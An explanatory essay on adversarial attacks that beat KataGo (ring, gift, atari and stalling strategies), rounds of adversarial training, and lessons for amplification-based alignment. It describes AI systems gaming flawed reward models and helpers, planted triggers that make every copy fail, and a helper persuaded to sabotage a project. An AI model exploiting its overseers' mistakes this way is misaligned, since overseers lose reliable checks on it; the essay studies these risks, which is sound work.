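In the worked example, a search of 1,500 visits would give about 30 to the saving move, or 2%, which is the probability the policy network already gave it. The distillation target is therefore the same as the network's existing output, so training changes nothing and the next round starts from the same mistake. The extra visits that KataGo forces on unlikely moves during training don't help, because they also return 0.98. A search of 250,000 visits would find the saving move, but every full search would then take nearly 170 times as much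 computation, almost all of it in games without a ring in danger.

The loop can still learn about positions beyond the reach of its search, and with less computation than a deeper search would need, because knowledge can spread backwards from the capture over several rounds. Suppose the training games include positions in which White needs just one more attacking move. A search of 1,500 visits finds the capture immediately, and the network can learn that these positions are lost. In the next round, the search only has to reach such a position to establish that the ring is dead. It can then solve a two-move attack in about 50 visits, and a three-move attack in 2,500 instead of 125,000. After one more round, the three-move attack also takes about 50.

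A participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS* made a related argument, that the network needs only a roughly correct idea of rings for search to work out the rest. Results from a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions give this some support. A new adversary trained to beat it won 65% of games when the network used 4,096 visits but, FAR AI reports, only 27% when the network used 65,536. Far more additional search lowered the win rate against the original network by much less, although the two networks faced different adversaries.

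However, the correction can start to spread only if positions close to the capture come up in training. They seldom do in ordinary self-play, because both sides rate the ring as safe and the game moves on before a search of 1,500 visits could find the capture.

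## Do defences based on adversarial training hold?

If dangerous rings are too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn from them, the obvious remedy is to add more to its training games. David Wu began doing this in December 2022, and the adversary that had won 97% of its games eventually won none. Researchers then trained new adversaries against the defended networks, and so far these have beaten every network tested, usually by building a slightly different kind of ring.

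In adversarial training, a system trains on attacks against it so that it learns to resist them. Tseng and colleagues (AAAI 2025) studied two forms of it alongside their vision transformer. In KataGo's own method, some self-play games start with a ring already on the board. In the other, a victim and an adversary take turns training against each other.

### Three measures of robustness

A Go program is *human-robust* if its games contain no moment at which an ordinary player could take over and reliably win a game that the program would lose. An all-knowing observer picks the moment, so the player doesn't have to notice that anything is wrong. But the player gets no hindsight and must find the right moves on purpose. If lucky moves counted, a beginner who wastes moves capturing dead stones might look more robust than KataGo, because the habit can save a group, though only by luck. Beginners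 lose this habit as they improve.

*Training-compute robustness* is the cost of a successful attack. For a program $\pi$ it is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{\sigma}\,\{\,C(\sigma) : \sigma \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least a fraction } 1-p \text{ of games}\,\}$$

where $C(\sigma)$ is the computation needed to train the adversary $\sigma$, which may use no more computation per move than $\pi$ does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so an experiment can show only that $R_p$ is no higher than the cost of an attack that worked. For $p = 50\%$ there is always a trivial ceiling, the cost of training $\pi$ itself, because an identical program would win half the games. Tseng and colleagues therefore report most costs as a percentage of the victim's training compute.

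*Inference-compute robustness* is the rate at which a victim's results against an adversary improve as the victim searches more. For comparison, each victim also plays a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. If the victim needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy, it is poor at using extra search to correct its mistakes.

### Training KataGo on rings

Wu wrote the first set of ring positions by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy, and KataGo started only 0.08% of its self-play games from them. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged. By comparison, KataGo starts 14% of its self-play games from special positions of some kind.

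The original adversary's win rate collapsed only after several hundred million training steps, but KataGo's December 2023 network never loses to it. KataGo can therefore learn to defeat a fixed attack, but an attacker can keep training too. Wang and colleagues had already trained their adversary further against KataGo's May 2023 network, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits per move.

The December 2023 network had received 3.3 times as much training on ring positions as the one from May. Tseng and colleagues continued training the same adversary for several months, regularly replacing its opponent with KataGo's newest network. The adversary eventually won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits. It arranges the stones inside the ring in nearly the same way every time. The researchers suspect that it had to specialise because the defence had blocked other versions of the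 attack.

They told Wu, who added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May the adversary's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, a much faster decline than after the original attack.

Training for the next adversary started from the one Wang and colleagues had used against the May 2023 network and took only 293 more GPU-days. The new adversary won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it never trained against a victim using more than 1,024 visits. Its rings are larger and longer than the earlier ones. FAR AI's page *Positional adversarial training* lists ten sample games at 65,536 visits, five of them wins for the adversary. All ten were decided by at least 88.5 points, so the games still depend on whether one huge capture succeeds.

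Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended KataGo by hand, learned both of these ring attacks from the game records. With the fixed inner shape, Pelrine failed more than 20 times before beating the December 2023 network at 512 visits, and succeeded only after disguising the final threat as an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere in the same group. With the larger ring, Pelrine beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

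### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that don't involve rings. They took a version of the original adversary from before it learned to use rings and trained it against the December 2023 network. It won 91% of games against the network at 512 visits, though the network is already superhuman at 64 visits.

The new strategy exploits the superko rule, which in the version used here bans any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. A simplified example has three points in a row, next to an adversary group that will die unless it gets a second eye. The victim has a stone on the middle point:

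| Move | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Empty | Victim | Empty |
| Victim adds a stone | Victim | Victim | Empty |
| Adversary captures both | Empty | Empty | Adversary |
| Victim tries to recapture | Empty | Victim | Empty |

The last row is the same as the first and the rest of the board is unchanged, so the recapture is illegal. The victim has to play somewhere else, and the adversary then secures the second eye, which brings its dead group to life. The victim could get around the ban by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary must answer, because the board would then be different. The adversary therefore needs a position in which the victim has few threats.

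The victim gains nothing by adding the stone, with or without the superko rule. In a sample game from *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept making similar offers. At move 344, one of these offers brought a large dead group back to life, and 22 moves later the same thing happened on the other side of the board. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

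KataGo trains under superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. But in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a forum post about these experiments, Wu reports that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the superko rule changes. The choice of rule almost never matters in Go. The same shape also comes up fairly often in normal games through a different order of moves, and then it is harmless. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from the harmless cases.

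This blind spot is local and only two or three moves deep, so it can't come from counting liberties twice around a ring. Like the ring problem, though, it involves a rare exception to something the network has seen many times. The loop evidently leaves more than one kind of weakness in place.

Because the refutation is so close, search helps quickly. The adversary's win rate falls sharply once the victim has more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo without search, but failed several times at 256 and 512 visits. For the attack to work, the victim must rate a move in the area highly enough to play it, but not search the area enough to find the refutation. It becomes harder to meet both conditions as the victim searches more. After Wu added positions from the gift games to KataGo's training, the adversary lost all 200 of its test games against the May 2024 network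 at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu could add positions only after somebody had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate the search for new attacks by alternately training a victim and an adversary. The first victim, $v_0$, was Latest, the KataGo network from 2022, and the first adversary, $a_0$, was the original cyclic adversary. In round $n$, the victim trains against the previous adversary $a_{n-1}$ until it stops improving, and becomes $v_n$. The adversary then trains against a frozen copy of $v_n$ and becomes $a_n$.

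The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In the games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data for choosing moves. In preliminary tests, the victim often became much weaker at ordinary Go when games against the adversary made up 20% or more of the total, and it learned to resist the attack more slowly when they made up 5% or less.

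| Round | Defence (GPU-days) | Attack (GPU-days) | Most visits the new adversary trained against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

In total, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defences. The nine rounds of defence used 282 GPU-days, 1.3% of what it took to train Latest. Attacking became harder after the first few rounds, though unevenly. The researchers think part of the increase was avoidable, and that starting the round 4 adversary against a victim with very little search could have saved 420 GPU-days.

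To find out whether the victims forgot earlier attacks, Tseng and colleagues played every adversary against every victim. Each victim usually lost to the adversary trained to beat it, especially when the victim had 16 visits or fewer. Victims with at least 16 visits won most of their games against adversaries from earlier rounds. Newer adversaries usually beat older victims.

The grid shows no sign of the cycling that self-play can get stuck in. This was partly luck, because the researchers hadn't planned for the victims' training data to go back far enough to include games from all the earlier rounds, but it did. The adversaries kept no games from earlier rounds, but their newer attacks still worked on older victims.

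Even after training against an attack, a victim seldom learned to beat it every time. With 256 visits, it typically won more than 95% of games against the previous adversary. With almost no search, it stayed vulnerable throughout.

The final adversary, $a_9$, beats every victim in the series, even at 4,096 visits. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims when those had 16 visits or more, but this is more likely because they got stuck refining a mediocre attack than because the defence was starting to hold.

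The final adversary won 59% of games against the final victim, $v_9$, at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It forms a diamond of four stones and lets the victim surround them. In the game described on FAR AI's page *Iterated adversarial training*, the diamond is complete by move 39 and the victim's ring around it by move 80. The adversary finishes surrounding the ring at move 193, after which the victim can't save it, and captures it at move 231.

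### A fresh attack on the final victim

The final adversary had been trained against the whole series of victims. An outside attacker would normally see only the finished model, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries against $v_9$ alone.

The "atari" adversary started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. It leaves many of its own stones in atari, meaning they have one liberty left. It also gets the victim to build a long ring held together by bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-space gap between them. It is normally a strong connection, because if the opponent plays on one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play on the other.

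Once the ring is surrounded, the adversary threatens to split the joints. The victim connects them each time, which fills one of the ring's own liberties. In one sample game, the adversary makes its first such threat at move 217 and captures the ring at move 223. The victim could have saved itself by capturing one of the many adversary stones in atari.

This attack won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% as much compute as training the victim and the adversaries used in its defence. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and training it further had stopped helping.

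The "stalling" adversary was trained from the original cyclic adversary for another 211 GPU-days. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns, and in one game it placed its first stone at move 9. Nobody has established what the passing achieves. When the adversary plays Black, its strategy depends on a default KataGo setting that stops the victim from passing in reply and winning immediately on komi.

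Both adversaries used 600 visits per move, slightly more than a victim with 512, but superior search doesn't explain their success. Without search, the atari, stalling and gift adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of games against victims with 512 visits.

The results of $a_9$ show that $v_9$ still has weaknesses at 4,096 visits, so a new attacker might find them with more computation or a different starting point. The original cyclic adversary also struggled against heavy search until late in its training.

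### How much the defences improved

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Games the adversary won | Attack's share of the victim's training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest (2022) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic, fixed inner shape | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
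| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| $v_9$ | Final adversary $a_9$ | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| $v_9$ | Final adversary $a_9$ | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| $v_9$ | Atari | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| $v_9$ | Atari | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| $v_9$ | Stalling | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| $v_9$ | Stalling | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

(The original attack comes to 10% here, and not the 14% given by Wang and colleagues, because Tseng and colleagues put the cost of training Latest higher.)

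All the defended networks fail the human standard. An amateur could beat most of the ring attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring in time, since they have few liberties and cannot escape. The gift attack is even easier to avoid, because the player only has to keep the two stones.

The compute needed for an attack did rise, from 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary to 7,337 for $a_9$, counting all the adversaries it was developed from. But an attacker who already has one of the earlier adversaries needs much less. The larger-ring attack took only 293 additional GPU-days, and it still beat a network that had been training on rings for almost a year and a half.

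Extra search visits help the victims roughly as much as one would hope against the gift and atari adversaries. But the victims need more search to beat the strongest ring attacks than to beat copies of themselves.

Win rates alone can mislead here. A 59% win rate implies an exploitability of at least 0.18, compared with 0.95 for the original attack. But adversarial training lowered $v_9$'s ordinary strength by about 107 Elo points, so Latest, the network from which the defence started, beats it in 66% of games when both use 4,096 visits. That raises the lower bound to 0.32. The losses to $a_9$ are troubling because they come from a trap that an amateur could avoid.

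There is some evidence that the defence worked against attacks outside the training data. Over the first four rounds, the victims got better at resisting an adversary that was trained against KataGo's December 2023 network and was not used in their own training. After that they stopped improving. $a_9$ also won 36% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits without having trained against it. So nine rounds seem to have produced a broader defence than KataGo's training on hand-picked positions had by December 2023, although not a general one.

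These results also complicate the argument that KataGo misjudges rings because it rarely sees them. Nearly a fifth of the games in the alternating procedure were against an adversary that builds rings, more than 200 times the share Wu started with. The victims learned to handle the rings they saw but still misjudged others that look almost the same to a human. A general shortage of rings in training can't explain these mistakes, though the rings may have varied too little.

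The defended network also had little time to learn, since all nine rounds of defence totalled about 2% of the number of training steps Latest had already taken. KataGo's own networks trained on rings for much longer but saw far fewer of them. Nobody has yet trained a network for a long time on a large and varied supply of rings.

### Wu's view of the problem

Wu, who gave feedback on a draft of the paper, doesn't think the shape an adversary settles on means very much. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu points out that the number of different ring fights is enormous. The ring can be large or small, with or without an eye. The stones inside may be dead, alive or undecided, and the ring may be racing against another group to fill liberties. These features can combine, and each combination may need different play. An adversary needs only one weakness, so the one it finds reveals little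 about how many remain.

The same difficulty arises in ordinary fights between groups. Self-play produces plenty of those, and KataGo learns to handle them reasonably well, but this skill doesn't seem to carry over to rings.

In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu gives an example of a rule of thumb that breaks down. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't protect the group in the end, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonally next to it. But a group that loops back on itself can live with two eyes that both look false by this rule, a shape known as a two-headed dragon. The shape confuses people at first too, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it, while a network seems to need many examples covering many variations.

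Wu says in the same interview that adding positions by hand mostly works, and that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. Wu still considers the underlying problem unsolved, and expects that some large enough ring in the right surroundings will continue to fool the network.

### KataGo networks since 2024

Nobody appears to have published a test of an adversary trained specifically against a KataGo network newer than May 2024. Tseng and colleagues left out the larger networks that KataGo began releasing that month because their attack software needed more engineering work to run them.

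KataGo has changed a good deal since then. According to its training site, the project added two strong networks trained by outside contributors in March and April 2026, then switched to transformers in August. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably keeping the transformers from reaching their full strength. The site's ratings wouldn't reveal a weakness that all the networks share.

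KataGo's release notes from July 2024 to May 2026, the last of which is *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), contain nothing about rings or adversarial attacks. One experimental feature from October 2025 deals with blind spots. If a user follows a line of play until KataGo discovers a move it had missed, the program can remember this when the user steps back to an earlier position. This is useful for studying a game, but not during a real game, where moves can't be taken back.

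The newest networks have probably learned to handle most of the rings that beat their predecessors, but the experiments up to 2024 suggest that a new adversary would still beat them. A ring also beat the vision transformer, so changing the architecture doesn't guarantee a defence. Training a new adversary to test the newest networks might not take an enormous amount of computation if the existing adversaries are still a useful starting point, although each training game would take more computation because today's networks are larger.

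## What carries over from Go to alignment schemes built on amplification?

The blind spot for rings persisted through 50 million games of self-play, extensive search and more than a year of extra training. Christiano and colleagues describe IDA as closely related to expert iteration, the kind of loop that produced KataGo, so we might expect similar blind spots in a model trained by IDA. But the two loops differ in what they are meant to preserve, where they start, how real outcomes correct them and who looks for their mistakes. Most of these differences make the Go results less relevant to alignment, though one makes them more worrying.

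### A failure of skill

KataGo is still playing to win when it loses a ring of stones. Its training rewarded only winning, and it plays the move its search rates highest, but that rating is wrong. Christiano's definition of safety allows for mistakes made in pursuit of the intended goal, so by that standard a KataGo that falls for an amateur's trap is as safe as one that never loses.

In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) tries to separate skill from aims within Go. A well-aligned but weak player tries to win and usually fails, while a capable but misaligned player is very good at steering games towards some other outcome. Someone could build the misaligned player by combining a strong tree search with a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily, because the search would then steer games towards highly rated positions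 whether or not they helped the player win.

Any program like AlphaGo Zero does this to some extent, since its search favors positions that the value network overrates. But AlexMennen argues that the loop also corrects such errors when later positions turn out worse than predicted. Amplification therefore improves both skill and aims, while distillation loses a little of both because it copies imperfectly. On this view, IDA can tolerate some loss in distillation if the next round of amplification repairs it.

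That is a more realistic standard than requiring every step to preserve safety perfectly, but KataGo does not meet it in positions with rings. The later positions that its search reached usually contained the same ring and received the same wrong estimate, so the search produced no discrepancy that could reveal the error.

Christiano similarly distinguishes benign from malign failures. A failure is benign when a system handles an unfamiliar situation badly, and malign when the system keeps acting competently but toward a goal nobody intended. He doubts that anyone can eliminate benign failures in the worst case, or needs to. A Go engine's loss of a ring of stones is clearly benign in this sense.

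The two kinds of failure probably also have different causes. Training makes a model's behaviour intelligent only where the training data exercises it, so a part of the model that almost never runs during training can't be good at anything, including doing harm. KataGo blunders with rings because training seldom exercised its judgement of them. A malign failure would need to misuse abilities that training did exercise. Evidence that rare inputs cause blunders is therefore only weak evidence that they cause skilful misbehaviour.

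The line is harder to draw when a system misjudges what people want. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search works against what the person wants. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines a group of well-meaning helpers running into the same problem. The group asks "What does the user want?" and then asks which behaviour is best according to the answer. Each step looks innocent, but the group has created an optimiser with a goal that may be wrong.

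This objection considerably weakens the lesson for IDA. The Go experiments show that a model's judgement can be badly wrong in situations nobody has checked, but they don't suggest that amplification or distillation corrupts its intentions. Such errors threaten alignment mainly when other parts of the system rely on the model's judgement to decide what to aim for.

### A loop that starts from an exploitable network

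The inductive argument for IDA assumes a safe first model, but KataGo started from a random network that loses to anyone who knows the rules. KataGo's history therefore can't refute the claim that if one model is robust, the next will be too, because none of its models was robust.

KataGo's early networks were exploitable. Wang and colleagues examined games from the first part of the cyclic adversary's training, when it was beating one of the earliest networks, which played without search. That network misjudged liberties in many kinds of positions, and the team's Go expert could find no consistent strategy in the adversary's wins. This early attack didn't transfer well to later KataGo networks, and the finished cyclic attack didn't work well against the early one. Training apparently removed some weaknesses and left or introduced others.

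The vision transformer and the small convolutional network that Tseng and colleagues trained both lost to the cyclic adversary more often as they got better at Go. This does not show that training destroyed their robustness, because it measures resistance to only one adversary, which had learned to exploit the habits of strong players. Against the best possible opponent, a random network already has an exploitability of almost 1. The strongest KataGo network of 2022 lost every game to the cyclic adversary when it played without search, so its exploitability was also almost 1, though a different attack worked against it.

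The results therefore show an amplify-and-distill loop failing to make a player robust. To test whether such a loop can also make a robust player easier to exploit, researchers would need to start with a player that is already hard to exploit, in a game small enough to calculate exploitability exactly, and measure its exploitability after every round.

How much this helps IDA depends on how robust IDA's first useful model would be. That model imitates a person, and people can be attacked too. Christiano defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively, and proposes looking for attacks by brute force. Ten people working full time, each writing a query every 30 seconds, would produce about 2 million queries a year. By choosing queries likely to cause trouble, they might find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as they would with random queries, so Christiano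 thinks testing the equivalent of 100 million random queries would be easy.

Christiano would be surprised if such a search succeeded against a careful overseer who knew about the risks. He would feel fairly safe assuming that $10^8$ random queries contain no attack and quite unsafe assuming the same of $10^{30}$, and he doesn't know where in between the attacks would begin. That level of safety is a respectable starting point, but it falls well short of safety on every input.

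Such a test also needs a judge that can recognise a failure. Self-play may have produced thousands of dangerous rings, but KataGo didn't identify them as failures.

Christiano doesn't expect the first model to be perfectly secure, but plans for amplification to make successful attacks harder to find in each round. He calls this security amplification. A version of IDA that depends on it needs a loop that creates robustness, which KataGo's loop failed to do.

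The comparison is still loose, because the two kinds of amplification work differently. KataGo's search always evaluates a whole board, with the ring on it. In IDA, a team could split up the counting of the ring's liberties. One helper would list the empty points next to each stone, another would cross out the duplicates, and a third would count the rest. Nobody would have to judge the ring as a whole, and the count would be right for a ring of any size.

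Christiano accepts that some abilities are lost when a task is split this way. If no translator is allowed to see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and after enough rounds the group may be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. A strong player's feel for the whole board would probably be lost too.

KataGo did not meet IDA's starting premise, which is a good reason to reject the argument that IDA must fail because KataGo did. This objection is much stronger for a version of IDA that starts out secure than for one that is expected to become secure during training.

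### A true final score

A game of Go ends with a winner however badly the two players play. In the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner argued that this keeps AlphaGo Zero's policy from "departing reality entirely". Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. This partly motivated the 2018 experiments on toy problems.

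Another reader asked whether IDA is also grounded, because eventually a person answers without consulting a model. Steiner agreed that this is true when training data is collected, but not during the amplification step. A simulated game of Go still produces a winner in that step, while a model consulting its own copies gets no such signal. Both methods have some grounding, Go in the end of the game and IDA in the questions a person can answer alone, and both depend on a chain of estimates for everything further away.

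This difference strengthens the lesson for IDA. KataGo was trained with an exact, indisputable score that was easy to compute, yet its blind spot lasted for years. A loop without such a score should presumably do no better. Go is also a contest, so KataGo's training aimed directly at resisting an opponent. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so a successful attack would suggest that many other systems are vulnerable too. They concede, however, that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

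One good defense of IDA is that a human supervisor can object to the reasoning behind an answer without waiting for the result, whereas the score could correct KataGo only when a game reached the capture. A person who looked at these positions would have caught the mistake early. But this helps only if a person looks at the right questions and knows enough to judge them, and IDA exists because people don't know enough to judge many important questions.

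### An outside attacker and a frozen victim

The adversaries in Go were trained only to beat a KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. Ordinary IDA has no such adversary. $H$ asks subquestions to get a useful answer, and if $H$ knows that the helpers are bad at some kind of question, $H$ will try to avoid it. So even if the helpers have a blind spot, IDA's training may not run into it. This weakens the lesson from Go, at least for the training loop. Once developers release the finished model, outsiders can attack it much as they attacked KataGo.

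It matters less that the victim was frozen, because adversaries have also won games against defended networks. Wang and colleagues retrained their adversary against a KataGo network trained on rings, and it won 17.5% of 40 games when that network used 100,000 visits per move. They noted that this attack took more computation per unit of win rate than attacking an undefended network, and thought that much more training of the same kind might make the computation needed to exploit KataGo impractical. Tseng and colleagues also beat the later defences, although they think that adversarial training complicates attacks and may narrow the range of strategies that work.

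The victims in these later experiments could learn between attacks but not during one. A program that learned from each loss before the next game would be a harder target, but the experiments don't show how much harder.

A training process can act as the attacker without anyone intending it. Many developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. This training favours whatever scores well, including answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken. The reward model's weights, like KataGo's during the attacks, stay fixed until someone updates them. The attacks on defended KataGo networks used between 5% and 26% as much computation as training their victims did, and a developer who trains a large model against a small reward model could easily use a larger proportion.

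### Helper models

The main argument for concern starts with Gleave and McLean's (2023) observation, in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, that most plans for aligning a powerful AI (the main system) use other AI systems (helpers) to train or check it. If the main system can exploit a helper's mistakes, the plan may produce a misaligned main system even though the helper is aligned. Gleave had managed the KataGo project, and the paper uses its results to question the hope that such mistakes will disappear as AI gets more capable.

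KataGo's failure is one of skill, not aims, but a similar failure in a helper model can still matter for alignment. A helper with good aims may have poor judgement, and if it decides what another model gets rewarded for, its errors of judgement can become the other model's aims.

Gleave and McLean rate five approaches by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit its helper. They call the ratings subjective and did not base them on measurements.

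| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate between AIs | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative IDA | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The main system's ability to fool the helper depends on computing power and on how much it knows about the helper, from a rough idea of its methods to its full source code. Its incentive to do so depends mainly on whether the helper's output serves as the training signal. An auditing tool run once after training provides no such signal, so the main system gets few chances to learn how to fool it. Developers still create some pressure to fool the tool if they adjust the training and try again whenever a model fails the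 audit.

In imitative IDA, the helper is the model that first learned to imitate a person, and the main system is the model that the amplify-and-distill loop produces from it. There is little incentive to exploit weaknesses because training rewards $X$ for matching an answer rather than for getting a high score. The helper also has the goal of making the whole procedure succeed, so it has a reason to avoid asking its copies questions that might make them fail.

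The ability to attack is high because the system that asks the questions and the system that answers them are nearly the same, and a model may be better than any outsider at finding its own weak points. Gleave and McLean note in a footnote that this isn't guaranteed, since recognising an attack could be easier than inventing one. But they warn that if one part of the question tree becomes adversarial, its response could "infect" the other parts. Low incentive and high ability together give a medium risk.

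Christiano has considered both imitation and reinforcement learning for the distillation step. If $X$ were trained to get high ratings from the amplified system rather than to imitate it, $X$ would be about as able to exploit the helper, but its incentive to do so would no longer be low. The risk in this version of IDA would be high, as it is in scalable oversight.

A small calculation shows why the training signal matters so much. Suppose that one in 10,000 of a model's answers happens to hit a flaw in the helper and gets the top rating, although the answer is bad. A model that imitates typical answers will reproduce such an answer about once in 10,000 attempts. Now suppose that training generates $N$ answers, keeps the one with the highest rating, and teaches the model to give that one. The chance that the winner exploits the flaw is

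$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$$

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner exploits the flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99% |

The helper is equally reliable in every row. Only the amount of selection changes.

KataGo's training loop falls between imitation and reward training. The policy network imitates the search, but the search favors moves that the value network rates highly, so training creates pressure to find the value network's mistakes. It is mildly reassuring that KataGo didn't start building rings in self-play just because it overrated them. An overrated option causes trouble when it looks better than accurately rated alternatives, but KataGo probably seldom rated a ring that looked safe above other groups that looked safe.

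Not every flaw in a helper is dangerous. Gleave and McLean imagine a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, subtracts 10 for a crash, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block whenever the car sees certain stickers on road signs. This flaw would make the car very annoying but wouldn't kill anyone.

They estimate a 20% chance that researchers will solve the problem before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they will solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never will. By "solving" they mean only that nobody can in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. These figures are as subjective as those in the table, but they reflect considerable doubt that the problem will be solved without deliberate effort.

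### One bad answer in a tree of questions

Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line that tunnels under the river and a network of buses. $H$ splits the question into ten smaller ones, and the helpers split each of these into ten more. One helper reads a survey in which a contractor argues persuasively but wrongly that the riverbed is solid rock.

The helper reports solid rock, so the helper above it greatly underestimates the cost of the tunnel. Told that the tram is cheap and the ground is firm, $H$ drops a planned question about flooding during construction and asks how soon the trams could start running. The answer also assumes solid rock. No helper has tried to mislead anyone, and most have reasoned correctly from what they were told. $H$ recommends the tram, and distillation trains $X$ to make the same recommendation directly. In the next round, $X$ may rely on a similar survey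 without anyone asking about the riverbed.

The error spreads upwards because each answer depends on those below it, and sideways because $H$ uses early answers to choose later questions. How often this happens depends on how the helpers' failures are related. If $n$ subquestions each have a chance $p$ of a bad answer, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$P_{\text{independent}} = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

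The tree above has 10 + 100 = 110 subquestions. With $p$ at 0.1%, the chance is 10.4%, about a hundred times the rate for a single question.

At the other extreme, suppose the helpers never fail by chance, but one top-level question in a thousand contains something that makes every copy fail. Each subquestion still has a 0.1% chance of a bad answer, but the chance that the tree contains at least one bad answer is now also 0.1%, however large the tree is.

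| | Independent failures | Failures triggered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad answers per tree | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| The same if three copies vote on each answer | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| Chance if someone plants the trigger | 10.4%, or 0.03% with voting | 100% |

On typical questions, shared failures look less serious than independent ones because they are concentrated in the same few trees. A developer who tested the system on a few hundred random questions would probably see no failures. But voting does not reduce shared failures, and anyone who knows the trigger can cause them at will, as with KataGo's rings.

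Christiano makes the same distinction in *Universality and security amplification*, with copies of Christiano as the helpers. If each copy has an irresistible urge to destroy the world on one day in a million, a large group can easily overrule the occasional copy that has the urge. But if a clever argument can persuade one copy to sabotage the project, showing it to ten copies will persuade all ten.

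Real systems will have failures of both kinds. The example is also too pessimistic in assuming that a trigger reaches every subquestion. Most of the 110 questions about the tram don't involve the riverbed, and a helper who never sees the survey can't be fooled by it directly. If only one in ten subquestions passes on the trigger, 11 of the 110 helpers fail, and whether the final answer is still right depends on which 11.

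An answer can also do more damage than a wrong fact would, because if a helper passes on the survey's argument along with its conclusion, the argument may persuade the next reader too. Christiano raises a more speculative version of this worry, which is that a large group in effect selects for patterns of behaviour that are good at spreading through it, and some of these might begin to pursue goals of their own. He thinks this is probably solvable but finds it confusing, and says researchers lack the tools to analyse it.

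### Can fresh human feedback keep up?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disputes the step from vulnerable helpers to a failure of alignment. In discussions with Gleave in 2023, Greenblatt argued that ordinary training with human feedback already copes with a helper that isn't robust:

1. The main model finds an answer that the reward model overrates.
2. The answer turns up among those that people rate, and they mark it down.
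3. The reward model learns from this, and the trick stops working.
4. The main model finds another trick, and the process repeats.

The reward model only has to be roughly right about the kinds of answers the main model is currently giving, and fresh ratings keep it roughly right as those answers change. Developers also usually add a penalty that stops the main model from moving too far from where it started, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

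On this view, a fragile helper only means that training needs more human ratings. That is a problem of sample efficiency, or how much a model learns from each example. Greenblatt sees sample efficiency improving as models grow, and expects companies to keep improving it because human ratings cost money. If the reward model is fooled for a while, the product is somewhat worse but not dangerous. The raters do need to be hard to fool, but Greenblatt regards that as a separate problem. Greenblatt thinks much the same reasoning applies to debate and other forms of scalable oversight.

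Gleave accepted much of this. The reward model is only a training aid, so its remaining flaws don't matter if the main model ends up behaving well. After discussing it with Greenblatt, Gleave agreed that in the simplest case the problem is mostly sample efficiency. At worst, the main model keeps switching from one trick to another without settling, which makes it useless but probably not very dangerous.

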